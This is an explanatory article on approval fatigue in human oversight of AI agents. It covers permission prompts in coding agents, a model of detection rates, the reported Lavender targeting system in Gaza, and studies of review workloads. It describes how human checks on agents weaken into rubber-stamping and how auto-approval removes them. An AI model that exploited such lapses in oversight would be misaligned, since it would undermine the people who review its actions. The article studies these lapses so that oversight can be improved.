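# Approval fatigue in human oversight of AI agents

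## How people approve and audit the actions of AI agents

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests for approval accumulate. It matters for AI agents because many of them ask a person before they act, and the organisations that deploy them count on that person to catch mistakes. Some laws also require human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) interprets it as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. After several hundred harmless requests, a reviewer may keep approving without really reading. The process still looks much the same from the outside, because someone approves each request and the log records a human decision.

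An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a user's goal. There is no agreed definition, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but most current agents are built around a large language model that can use a set of tools. Oversight is pressing because these tools let an agent edit files, run commands, send messages or make payments, so a mistake can do more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer, such as deleting a database. A computer-use agent has an especially wide reach because it operates a whole browser or desktop by clicking and typing.

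### One coding task, from instruction to merged change

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a billing program that charges some customers twice. The agent begins by reading the code, which changes nothing and usually needs no approval. The developer may want to see a plan before the agent does anything else. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode that normally blocks edits until the developer approves or rewrites the plan. When accepting the plan, the developer also chooses whether to review each edit or let the agent continue without routine prompts.

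Next the agent edits files and runs tests. In Claude Code's Manual mode, most edits, shell commands and network connections trigger a permission prompt, a request the agent shows a person before it acts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers in Codex, a rival product: a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach, and an approval policy, which sets when the agent must ask. Under the standard preset, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but asks before writing outside the folder or using the network. In both setups, the developer gets a prompt if the agent needs to download a testing library, but only Manual mode prompts the developer if the agent rewrites the line that calculates the charge.

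The reviewer at this stage may be another model instead of a person. Recent versions of Claude Code start by default in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions for the user, and Codex users can send approval requests to a reviewer agent.

When the fix is ready, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. On GitHub, a code-hosting site whose own agent is Copilot, people then make two more decisions. Automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and other secrets, wait until someone clicks a button to approve them. Then a reviewer reads the change and approves the merge. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that users' approvals of their own Copilot pull requests do not count towards the required number, so someone else has to review the change.

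GitHub made two human approval steps easier to remove in 2026. In March, it let administrators drop the wait for approval before Copilot coding agent's workflows run (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). In September, it let them count an approval from Copilot's code reviewer towards the total a pull request requires, though this setting is off by default (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

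A security team may still review the logs after the merge. Codex can export a record of which tool calls went ahead and whether a user or a configuration setting allowed them.

### Before, during, after, and by sample

The billing fix contains several different kinds of human check, and they fail in different ways.

Approval before an action is the only form of oversight that makes the agent wait for an answer. It can prevent a harm completely, but it delays the work, and the reviewer has to judge a single step without seeing its result. Some systems let the reviewer do more than answer yes or no. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents offer both a plain confirmation and a "return of control", where the person can change an action's parameters or add context before it runs.

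With interruption, the agent keeps running while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong, but nothing forces the person to watch. Experienced users may still prefer to work this way. The same report cites measurements by Anthropic which suggest that they more often auto-approve, letting the agent act without asking for each action, but also interrupt more often.

Reviewers of finished work can see the whole result and any test results. This is often better for code, since a single edit may make no sense until the others are in place, and a bad change on a separate branch is easy to discard. But it is too late to stop an email the agent has already sent or a payment it has made.

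An audit comes later still and usually covers only a sample, *b* of the *N* actions taken. It can expose a recurring problem, so that someone retrains the system or tightens its permissions, but it does little for a customer whose record the agent has already damaged. Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction between real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, and systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for a decline in performance across many reports.

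IMDA sorts deployments into four levels by how much a person is involved:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** The person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.
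- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval while it works, though people may audit its actions afterwards.

Claude Code's Manual mode is near the top of this list and its auto mode is near the bottom, so the level depends more on the settings than on the product. The level can also change during a project. By default in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that IMDA uses as a case study, approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval of a shell command is permanent for that project or command. A developer who approves a command once may therefore never see a prompt for it again.

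IMDA considers continuous oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, so it does not recommend the top level for all of them. It advises organisations to reserve approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything else users choose to mark. This advice covers when an agent must ask for approval, but not how carefully people review its requests.

### What approval is for

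In *Humans in the Loop*, legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons a regulator might want a person involved in an automated decision, and complain that policymakers seldom specify which they have in mind. Some of these reasons, such as protecting jobs or slowing a process down, have nothing to do with accuracy. For agents, three purposes matter most.

The obvious purpose of human review is to prevent harm by catching errors. Crootof and colleagues give the example of MIDAS, a system that Michigan used to find fraud in unemployment claims. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when it ran without human involvement. When a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong. The comparison is rough, since the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that human review can prevent many errors and still miss many others.

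A person can also supply information that the system lacks. A program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may be based on the reasonable assumption that blood transfusions are available. If the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them, that assumption fails, even though the program made no error on the facts it was given. In the billing example, the developer may know that one customer really did order twice.

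The remaining purpose is to assign responsibility to a human. Under the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution, and that person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry (MDDI) likewise stressed that humans are ultimately accountable.

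People can accept responsibility for work without examining it, because signing takes a second and an examination may take an hour. Under the kernel's rule, a contributor who signs off on a thousand unread lines is as responsible as one who checked them all, but the signature doesn't make the code safer. Crootof and colleagues think it is legitimate to hold people responsible if they had the power, information, judgment and time to decide. They also describe people who were blamed despite having none of these, which sometimes shielded the designers and managers who could better have prevented the accident. The published accounts of Lavender, an Israeli military targeting system, raise this problem in its gravest form.

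The person approving an agent's actions often has a mild conflict of interest as well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user is usually also its overseer. For example, a developer who wants a billing bug fixed by lunchtime also has to pause the agent fixing it to review its actions. GitHub's second-reviewer rule separates the two roles, but it takes up another person's time.

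### The four outcomes of a review

Suppose each proposed action is either good or bad, where "bad" means it should be rejected. This is a simplification, because two careful reviewers may disagree. As *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) stresses, whether an action is too risky depends on context and on how much risk the person will tolerate. But once there is a standard to judge by, a review can end in only four ways.

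| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad action** (share *p* of all actions) | caught: *s* | missed: 1 − *s* |
| **Good action** (share 1 − *p*) | wrongly blocked: *f* | correctly passed: 1 − *f* |

The error rate, *p*, is the share of an agent's proposed actions that should be rejected. The detection rate, *s*, is the share of bad actions that the reviewer rejects when shown them, and the false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of good actions that the reviewer rejects. Both *s* and *f* are needed to judge how well a reviewer tells good actions from bad. Someone who rejects half of all actions at random has *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.5, and so does not distinguish between them at all. A reviewer who becomes stricter will usually reject more bad actions and more good ones, so the two rates tend to rise together.

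The approval rate, the share of all proposed actions that the reviewer approves, follows from these:

approval rate = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 20 are bad (*p* = 0.02), a careful reviewer who blocks 90% of bad actions (*s* = 0.9) and 5% of good ones (*f* = 0.05) catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly blocks 49 good actions. The approval rate is 93%. If the same reviewer becomes careless, with *s* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.01, they miss 14 bad actions instead of 2. The approval rate rises only to 98%, mostly because the reviewer blocks fewer good actions. Someone watching only the approval rate might think the agent had improved.

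A high approval rate is, by itself, weak evidence of how carefully people review an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that manual review can become habitual, which may well be right. But a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the proposed actions were bad, and a reviewer who rejected 3% of prompts at random would approve 97% whatever the agent did. Anthropic also acknowledges that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

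Estimating *s* requires knowing in advance which actions are bad. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the researchers knew this because they had chosen actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. In the group that relied on ordinary human approval, participants approved 96 (40%) of the 238 such actions that appeared in permission prompts, which puts *s* at about 0.6.

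### What counts as approval fatigue

We can't tell from an *s* of 0.6 why people missed the other 40%, but approval fatigue is one possible reason. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, engineers at Anthropic describe it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve after a lot of clicking. Accumulated requests cause the fatigue, and the effect that matters is a fall in *s*.

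Despite its name, approval fatigue can affect a well-rested reviewer, who may approve a request because the last two hundred were fine. Tiredness is a separate problem that worsens all of a reviewer's work, including the first prompt of the day, and is relieved by sleep. The two often occur together. *Oversight Has a Capacity* describes a hypothetical reviewer who, by the three-hundredth routine approval, is both worn out and inclined to approve out of habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and skipping review under time pressure. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and need not mean that people have come to trust the agent.

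Some reviewers lack the expertise to judge an action even when they examine it closely. IMDA mentions people who "vibe code" (build software by describing what they want) and may not have the engineering knowledge to assess the agent's code.

Other approvers know enough to judge an action but lack the facts about it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) observes that permission prompts show commands but not what those commands will do to the user's files. A request to run a Python file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. CodeBuddy tries to address this by explaining complex commands and their side effects in plain language, which helps only if the missing fact concerns the command on the screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside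 that action. For example, reading a customer list can be fine, and so can sending an email, but not if the email contains the list.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish these cases using three conditions for effective monitoring. The relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. If the overseer sees only a bare command, the relevant information is not available. If the overseer lacks expertise, they fail to interpret it correctly. Approval fatigue mostly makes overseers less likely to notice it.

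The timing of a low *s* also helps explain it. If *s* is low from the first prompt, the reviewer probably lacks information or expertise. If it starts high and falls as prompts accumulate, while the reviewer and the kind of action stay the same, approval fatigue is a better explanation. If *s* then recovers after a night's sleep, ordinary tiredness probably played a large part.

A prompt that carries no useful information gives people little reason to read the next one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 31 involved uninformative prompts. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, accepting the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

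## What was reported about human approval in the Lavender system

A prominent account of people approving a machine's output without examining it comes from the war in Gaza. On 3 April 2024, two Israeli sister publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published an investigation into Lavender, a program the Israeli military used in its search for suspected militants. The investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting tools. The military disputes much of their account, including what Lavender is.

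### What the officers described

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Someone first had to cross-check the evidence that the person held a senior position, find his address and establish when he was there. That was manageable for a few dozen people. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as it had treated senior commanders, whatever their rank. Intelligence staff could not repeat the old process for tens of thousands of people, many of whom they had never tracked.

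According to Abraham, the army used Lavender to fill the gap. The program learned the characteristics of known militants and looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and people chose the threshold above which someone became a potential target. Four of the sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said 37,000 was the peak, because the number changed whenever the threshold did.

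About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. Lavender had correctly identified a Hamas affiliation in 90% of them, and the army then gave officers sweeping permission to adopt its lists. Officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the program had marked someone. For junior suspects, the only remaining human check was to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each name, checked dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

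By B.'s account, a strike depended on an assessment of how many civilians it would kill as well as on those 20 seconds. But other sources described that assessment as largely automatic. The army fixed the acceptable number in advance, at up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior suspect. According to the later chapters of *'Lavender'* (2024), as reprinted by TRANSCEND Media Service, software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have fled.

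### What 20 seconds could catch

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, it would take almost 6,200 hours. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

These figures are only illustrations. None of the sources said that analysts reviewed all 37,000 names or that the army attacked everyone on the list. The 10% error rate is also uncertain, because it came from one early sample and the threshold later changed. B. told Abraham that on days when targets ran out, the army attacked at a lower threshold, which would probably have raised the error rate. The standard for a correct identification was also loose. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants.

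In the notation introduced earlier, the error rate *p* was about 0.1. The detection rate *s* depended on what the check could reveal, and a check of the target's sex can only catch a wrong name if it belongs to a woman. If one in ten of the wrong names did, analysts would remove 370 of them and approve the other 3,330, lowering the list's error rate from 10% to 9.1%. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. These men would all pass the check, even if an alert analyst spent an hour confirming that the voice on the phone was male.

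This makes Lavender an imperfect example of approval fatigue. B. said that analysts ran fuller checks at first and relaxed once the system seemed to be right most of the time, which fits approval fatigue. But the relaxed check then became the protocol, so even an analyst who stayed attentive would have had no instruction to look at the evidence that mattered.

Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One argued that in wartime the army can't use an intelligence officer's time on every junior militant, so it has to accept a margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right about the soldier, but preferring the machine's judgment to a human's gives no reason to think that a human's stamp of approval on it protects anyone.

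### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the report in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own additional restrictions.

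The IDF (2024) gave a longer account that June and last updated it in October 2026. According to the IDF, a trained analyst must identify the target and may not rely solely on a person's presence in Lavender. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing military, legal and humanitarian considerations. Each strike needs its own assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm, so commanders may not approve strikes by category. The IDF says its tools reduce mistakes by giving the analyst more of the relevant intelligence. The Jerusalem Post quotes a similar IDF statement, which credited the tools with making a "human-led process" more accurate.

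The officers described Lavender as a program that rates people, but the IDF describes it as a database that does not. In addition to the interviews, Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre explained how a targeting system ranked people by their similarity to known militants, and how his staff then set a threshold. The speaker stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture makes a rating system more plausible, but it took place before the war, so it is not evidence of how analysts used one during the war.

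The conflict is less direct on how carefully people reviewed the names. The IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war, so both could be accurate. Elliott (2024) reconciles them in *Expedient or Reckless?* by suggesting, roughly, that the military built the tools to help analysts, but people began using them to validate targets under the pressure of the war. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, also observes that the IDF has not explicitly denied the 20-second review. He cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who defend the process as careful, and Mimran says that lawyers and commanders sometimes send machine-proposed targets back. A count of those rejections would be more informative than either side's description, but neither the IDF's statements nor Elliott's article includes one.

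As his own evidence of haste, Elliott cites the IDF's announcement that it hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour. He guesses that about ten military lawyers were reviewing targets at any time, which would leave each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, and he doubts that this allowed a diligent review. However, the army may have vetted some of those targets before the war. Those strikes also came more than a week before the reported decision to adopt Lavender's lists, so their pace is weak evidence about the 20-second check. In a comment below the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that many strikes do not need a lawyer's review and that Elliott had trusted anonymous sources too readily.

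Outside researchers have not been able to settle the matter. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that the evidence suggests speed took priority over accuracy, but says that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) reports that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding is relevant to how often such tools are wrong, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked their output.

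### "Autonomous in all but name"

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. A decision support system only gives information to a person, who then decides. Even on the officers' account, Lavender is a decision support system, because someone approved each name.

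Critics can reply that the approval made no difference. If an analyst accepts every man the program marks, the program determines which men are on the list, and software that recognises male voices could replace the analyst without changing the list. One of the main objections to autonomous weapons is that nobody judges whether a particular person may be killed, and that objection would apply equally here.

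Blanchard and Bruun do not make so strong a claim about Lavender, but they support part of the reasoning. They argue that a system's category can depend on how an army configures and uses it. The American Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages targets on its own. They also warn that over-reliance can turn the human into a "passive approver". ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) makes the broader claim that automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence) and short decision times turn supervision of autonomous systems into rubber-stamping.

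Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, accepts that a person still decided and does not classify Lavender as an autonomous weapon, although it finds the reports deeply troubling. The classification depends largely on the definition. Sowemimo (2026) contrasts a narrow American definition, which excludes decision-support tools, with a Red Cross definition that Sowemimo interprets as covering a system with autonomy in any one stage of identifying, selecting or attacking a target. Lavender might qualify under the Red Cross definition.

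A better reply is that people set the rules before any analyst saw a name. By the officers' own account, people decided that junior militants could be bombed at home, set the threshold, and fixed the number of civilians a strike could kill. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because of bad human rules, not malfunctioning machines. Experts who spoke to +972 Magazine for a follow-up article, which was far more hostile to the Israeli campaign, also attributed the killing to human decisions.

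Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that the 20-second review is one step in a longer process. He says a more senior intelligence officer vets the analyst's conclusion before other people decide whether and how to attack. He also thinks soldiers often trust their own instincts over a machine's output. Schmitt had no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF used Lavender, and he called the published accounts "exceptionally troubling" if taken at face value.

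These replies are convincing about responsibility. Commanders who choose a threshold are responsible for what follows, and "autonomous in all but name" is misleading if it suggests otherwise. But a threshold applies to thousands of people, and it cannot pick out the one man who borrowed a militant's phone. His life depends on whether anyone later checks who he is. According to the officers, nobody had to do this for junior suspects, while the IDF says an analyst and an intelligence officer both had to. The dispute about autonomy therefore depends largely on which account is true.

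The legal duty to verify a target extends beyond the final approver. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Israel is not a party to the protocol, but the rule probably also binds states as customary law. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty applies at every stage, including when an army decides who counts as a target and which characteristics a program should look for. On his view, an army could prevent many wrong names from reaching an analyst. He uses the +972 report as an illustration because its factual basis is disputed.

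### Five conditions, and how far they apply to software agents

If the officers were right, five conditions weakened the human check. Coding agents meet most of them in a milder form.

| Condition | Lavender, as the officers described it | A coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Many recommendations | Up to 37,000 names | Sometimes hundreds of permission prompts in a session |
| Pressure for output | Shouted demands for more targets | A developer who wants the task finished |
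| A machine believed accurate | 90% correct in an early sample | A long run of safe, routine requests |
| A check that cannot reveal the error | Confirming that the target is male | Reading a command without seeing its effects |
| Little feedback | No follow-up on whom a strike had killed | Tests that expose some errors and miss others |

In previous wars, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's reprint, Israeli intelligence checked after an assassination whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him. The sources said the army dropped this step for junior suspects to save time, and that they often did not know whether the target was dead. Because the officers almost never rejected a name and nobody investigated afterwards, they had little chance of discovering that the 90% figure was out of date. A weak check can therefore make a machine look more reliable, because people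 discover fewer of its errors.

The comparison with software has limits, most obviously in the stakes. A strike on the wrong house kills people and cannot be reversed. A developer can usually undo a coding agent's bad edit, though some other agent actions are also hard to reverse.

Feedback is also usually better in software. Failed tests alert the developer within minutes, and a customer who is charged twice will probably complain. A stolen password is closer to the Lavender case because the developer may never learn that the agent leaked it.

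Approval systems also differ in who is harmed by a careless approval. A developer who approves a command that wipes their own laptop has a strong reason to read the next one. With Lavender, the harm fell on the people on its list, who had no part in the review and no way to contest it. Agents that handle other people's medical records or bank accounts fall between these cases, because the person clicking "approve" may never meet the person harmed.

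Lavender's error rate probably also differs from a coding agent's. At 10%, a reviewer with the right evidence could have found several wrong names a day. A good coding agent may propose something harmful far less often, and rarity itself makes errors easier to miss. No one measured how many wrong names the Lavender analysts caught, so the case cannot provide a detection rate for people who supervise software.

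## How volume sets the time available for each approval

The average time a reviewer has for each decision (*t*) is the time they spend reviewing (*T*) divided by the number of decisions they make (*n*):

*t* = *T* / *n*

A developer who spends 30 minutes a day answering 200 permission prompts has 9 seconds for each. That is less than half the 20 seconds one officer said he spent on each name from Lavender. Switching from other work takes some of that time. If the developer needs 4 seconds to recall what the agent was doing, 5 seconds remain for reading the command.

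An uneven split can make better use of the same half hour. If the developer dismisses 180 harmless prompts in 2 seconds each, 24 minutes remain for the other 20, or 72 seconds each. But this works only if they can recognise a harmless prompt in 2 seconds, and some harmful ones look just as routine.

If a proper check takes one minute, a reviewer with half an hour can check only 30 of the 200 prompts. Checking them all would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which may be more time than the agent saved.

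Agents can increase *n* much faster than an organisation can increase *T*. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* describes a developer who starts a dozen agent sessions before lunch. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository. According to estimates by AI models, on a small but growing share of the days people contributed, one person's changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours to write without AI. Someone who reads code five times as fast as they write it would need about five hours to review one such day's changes.

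### When work arrives faster than people can review it

Suppose a team opens 50 pull requests a day and its reviewers can properly read 40. If the reviewers keep to that standard, the queue grows by 10 a day. After 20 working days, 200 pull requests are waiting, and a new one waits five days for review. The team can avoid the queue by shortening the average review by a fifth, so that all 50 fit into the day, or by approving 10 a day unread.

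These responses affect safety differently. A queue doesn't change the detection rate *s*, because every bad change still gets a full review, but urgent repairs wait along with everything else. Shorter reviews lower *s* by an amount that depends on what the reviewers skip. The effect of leaving changes unread depends mostly on the default. If unread changes merge, *s* is zero for that group. When reviewers catch 90% of the bad changes they read and a fifth of all changes merge unread, the overall detection rate is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, provided bad changes are spread evenly between the read and unread groups. If the team closes unread changes instead, it keeps out the bad ones but loses the good work too.

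Permission prompts queue up less because each agent stops until someone answers. A slow answer leaves the agent idle and the developer impatient, and the developer can usually turn on auto-approve in a few clicks.

All three responses appeared in 2026 at Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026), written by one of its maintainers, reports that open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. The maintainers limited most outside contributors to three open pull requests at a time and began closing those that were unlikely to get a review. Lamb also says that maintainers increasingly approve changes, apparently because a coding agent has approved them, and that this harms the code. He used to feel that anyone who had taken the trouble to write a change deserved a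 careful reply, but he gave that up once creating a pull request took far less effort than reviewing one.

### Deadlines and output targets

People notice a queue quickly because someone is usually waiting for the work in it. But a hurried approval looks the same in the log as a careful one, and a bug it lets through may not surface for months. A manager who sets a deadline, or a target for merged changes, therefore adds pressure on reviewers to work faster but not to be more careful. Reviewers can meet the target by reading less of each change or by not reading some at all.

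Developers report pressure to review code faster. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at a large software company. Three of its four authors work at Microsoft. In the survey, 41% said they felt this pressure at least half the time. Among those who could compare with the period before AI-assisted coding, 42% felt it more often than before and 13% less often. One interviewee said of hurried colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review", and another mentioned having to merge three pull requests a week.

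Many organisations would struggle to measure the harm from hurried reviews. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Only 22% said their organisations tracked defects that reached production, and 24% said theirs tracked no code review metrics at all. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and stands to benefit from the survey's best-known result, that 45% consider review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

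In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then it was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

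The target may not have caused the surge, since output barely changed when the officer announced the target and rose mainly as each developer used AI more. But the target counted merged pull requests, so a change that nobody had read earned the same credit as one that a colleague had spent an hour reviewing.

### How much more code there is to review

At Meta, code changes have become both larger and more frequent. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines in each change landed by a human rose 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer rose 51%, and the paper attributes more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, by an amount the paper does not disclose, and some large groups had thousands of reviews pending. Adams and colleagues use these figures to argue for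 an automated system that reviews low-risk changes.

If the two increases can be multiplied, the lines to review per developer roughly tripled (2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Adams and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it could be wrong if the two averages cover different sets of changes. If it is right, and developers spend as many hours reviewing as before, each line gets about a third as much review time as before. Lines are a crude measure of work, because a thousand lines of renamed variables may need less thought than ten lines that transfer money.

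Much of the extra code never becomes a finished product, or at least not quickly. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Using all three generations of tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) raised commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%, projects by 50%, and software releases by only 30%.

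The comparison between commits and releases is slightly unfair. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. Excluding those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, including review. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and at high values, plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights on code (*C*) and human effort (*H*), gives output *Y* as:

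*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Starting from *C* = *H* = 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26% unless people also do more.

The human stages in this estimate include testing software and deciding what is worth releasing, as well as review. A team may also put more changes into each release. The gap is better evidence of delay or abandoned work than of careless approval, because a company that approved everything without reading it would probably have released more.

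### Whether AI reviewers relieve human ones

Reviewers can try to reduce their load by giving some of the reading to another model. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of respondents had used AI to review code, but none of the study's measures of AI review was linked to less difficulty in keeping up. People who used it reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it.

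This doesn't show that AI review is useless. The survey covers one company, about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and the same reviewers might have been further behind without the tools. Of the reviewers, 68% said AI had made their reviewing faster and 78% said it had made it better. Faster reviewers can still fall behind if the number of changes grows more quickly than their speed.

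AI review also adds decisions, because somebody has to judge the AI's comments. Of the respondents who described how they handled AI comments on other people's changes, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. Over a quarter found AI feedback difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. Trusting the comments would save reviewers that time, but 54% said the AI missed important issues at least half the time.

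### Slower review and shallower review

A change can take two days to approve because someone read it carefully or because it sat in a queue before a ten-second look. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined waiting time and comments for 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub. The median time from opening to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. The extra hours were probably spent waiting, since closer reading would usually produce more comments. However, the study did not measure code quality, so the drop in comments could also reflect better code from the agents.

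The evidence of thinner review is stronger at the company with the doubling target. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The table gives these shares as rough counts for every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
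| A human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but almost all the growth was in silent approvals and changes that no human reviewed. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This is consistent with people having a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approving the rest without it. A silent approval can also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so the table doesn't show how many of the 146 were careless.

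Automated review expanded over the same period, from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, so a model had reviewed many of the 99. But the limit on the human contribution to *s* was lower. If bad changes were spread evenly, people could catch at most 68% of them, even if they caught every one they looked at. The true limit may have been higher, because late in the period the company began using AI review and automatic approval for some changes, which may have been safer than the rest.

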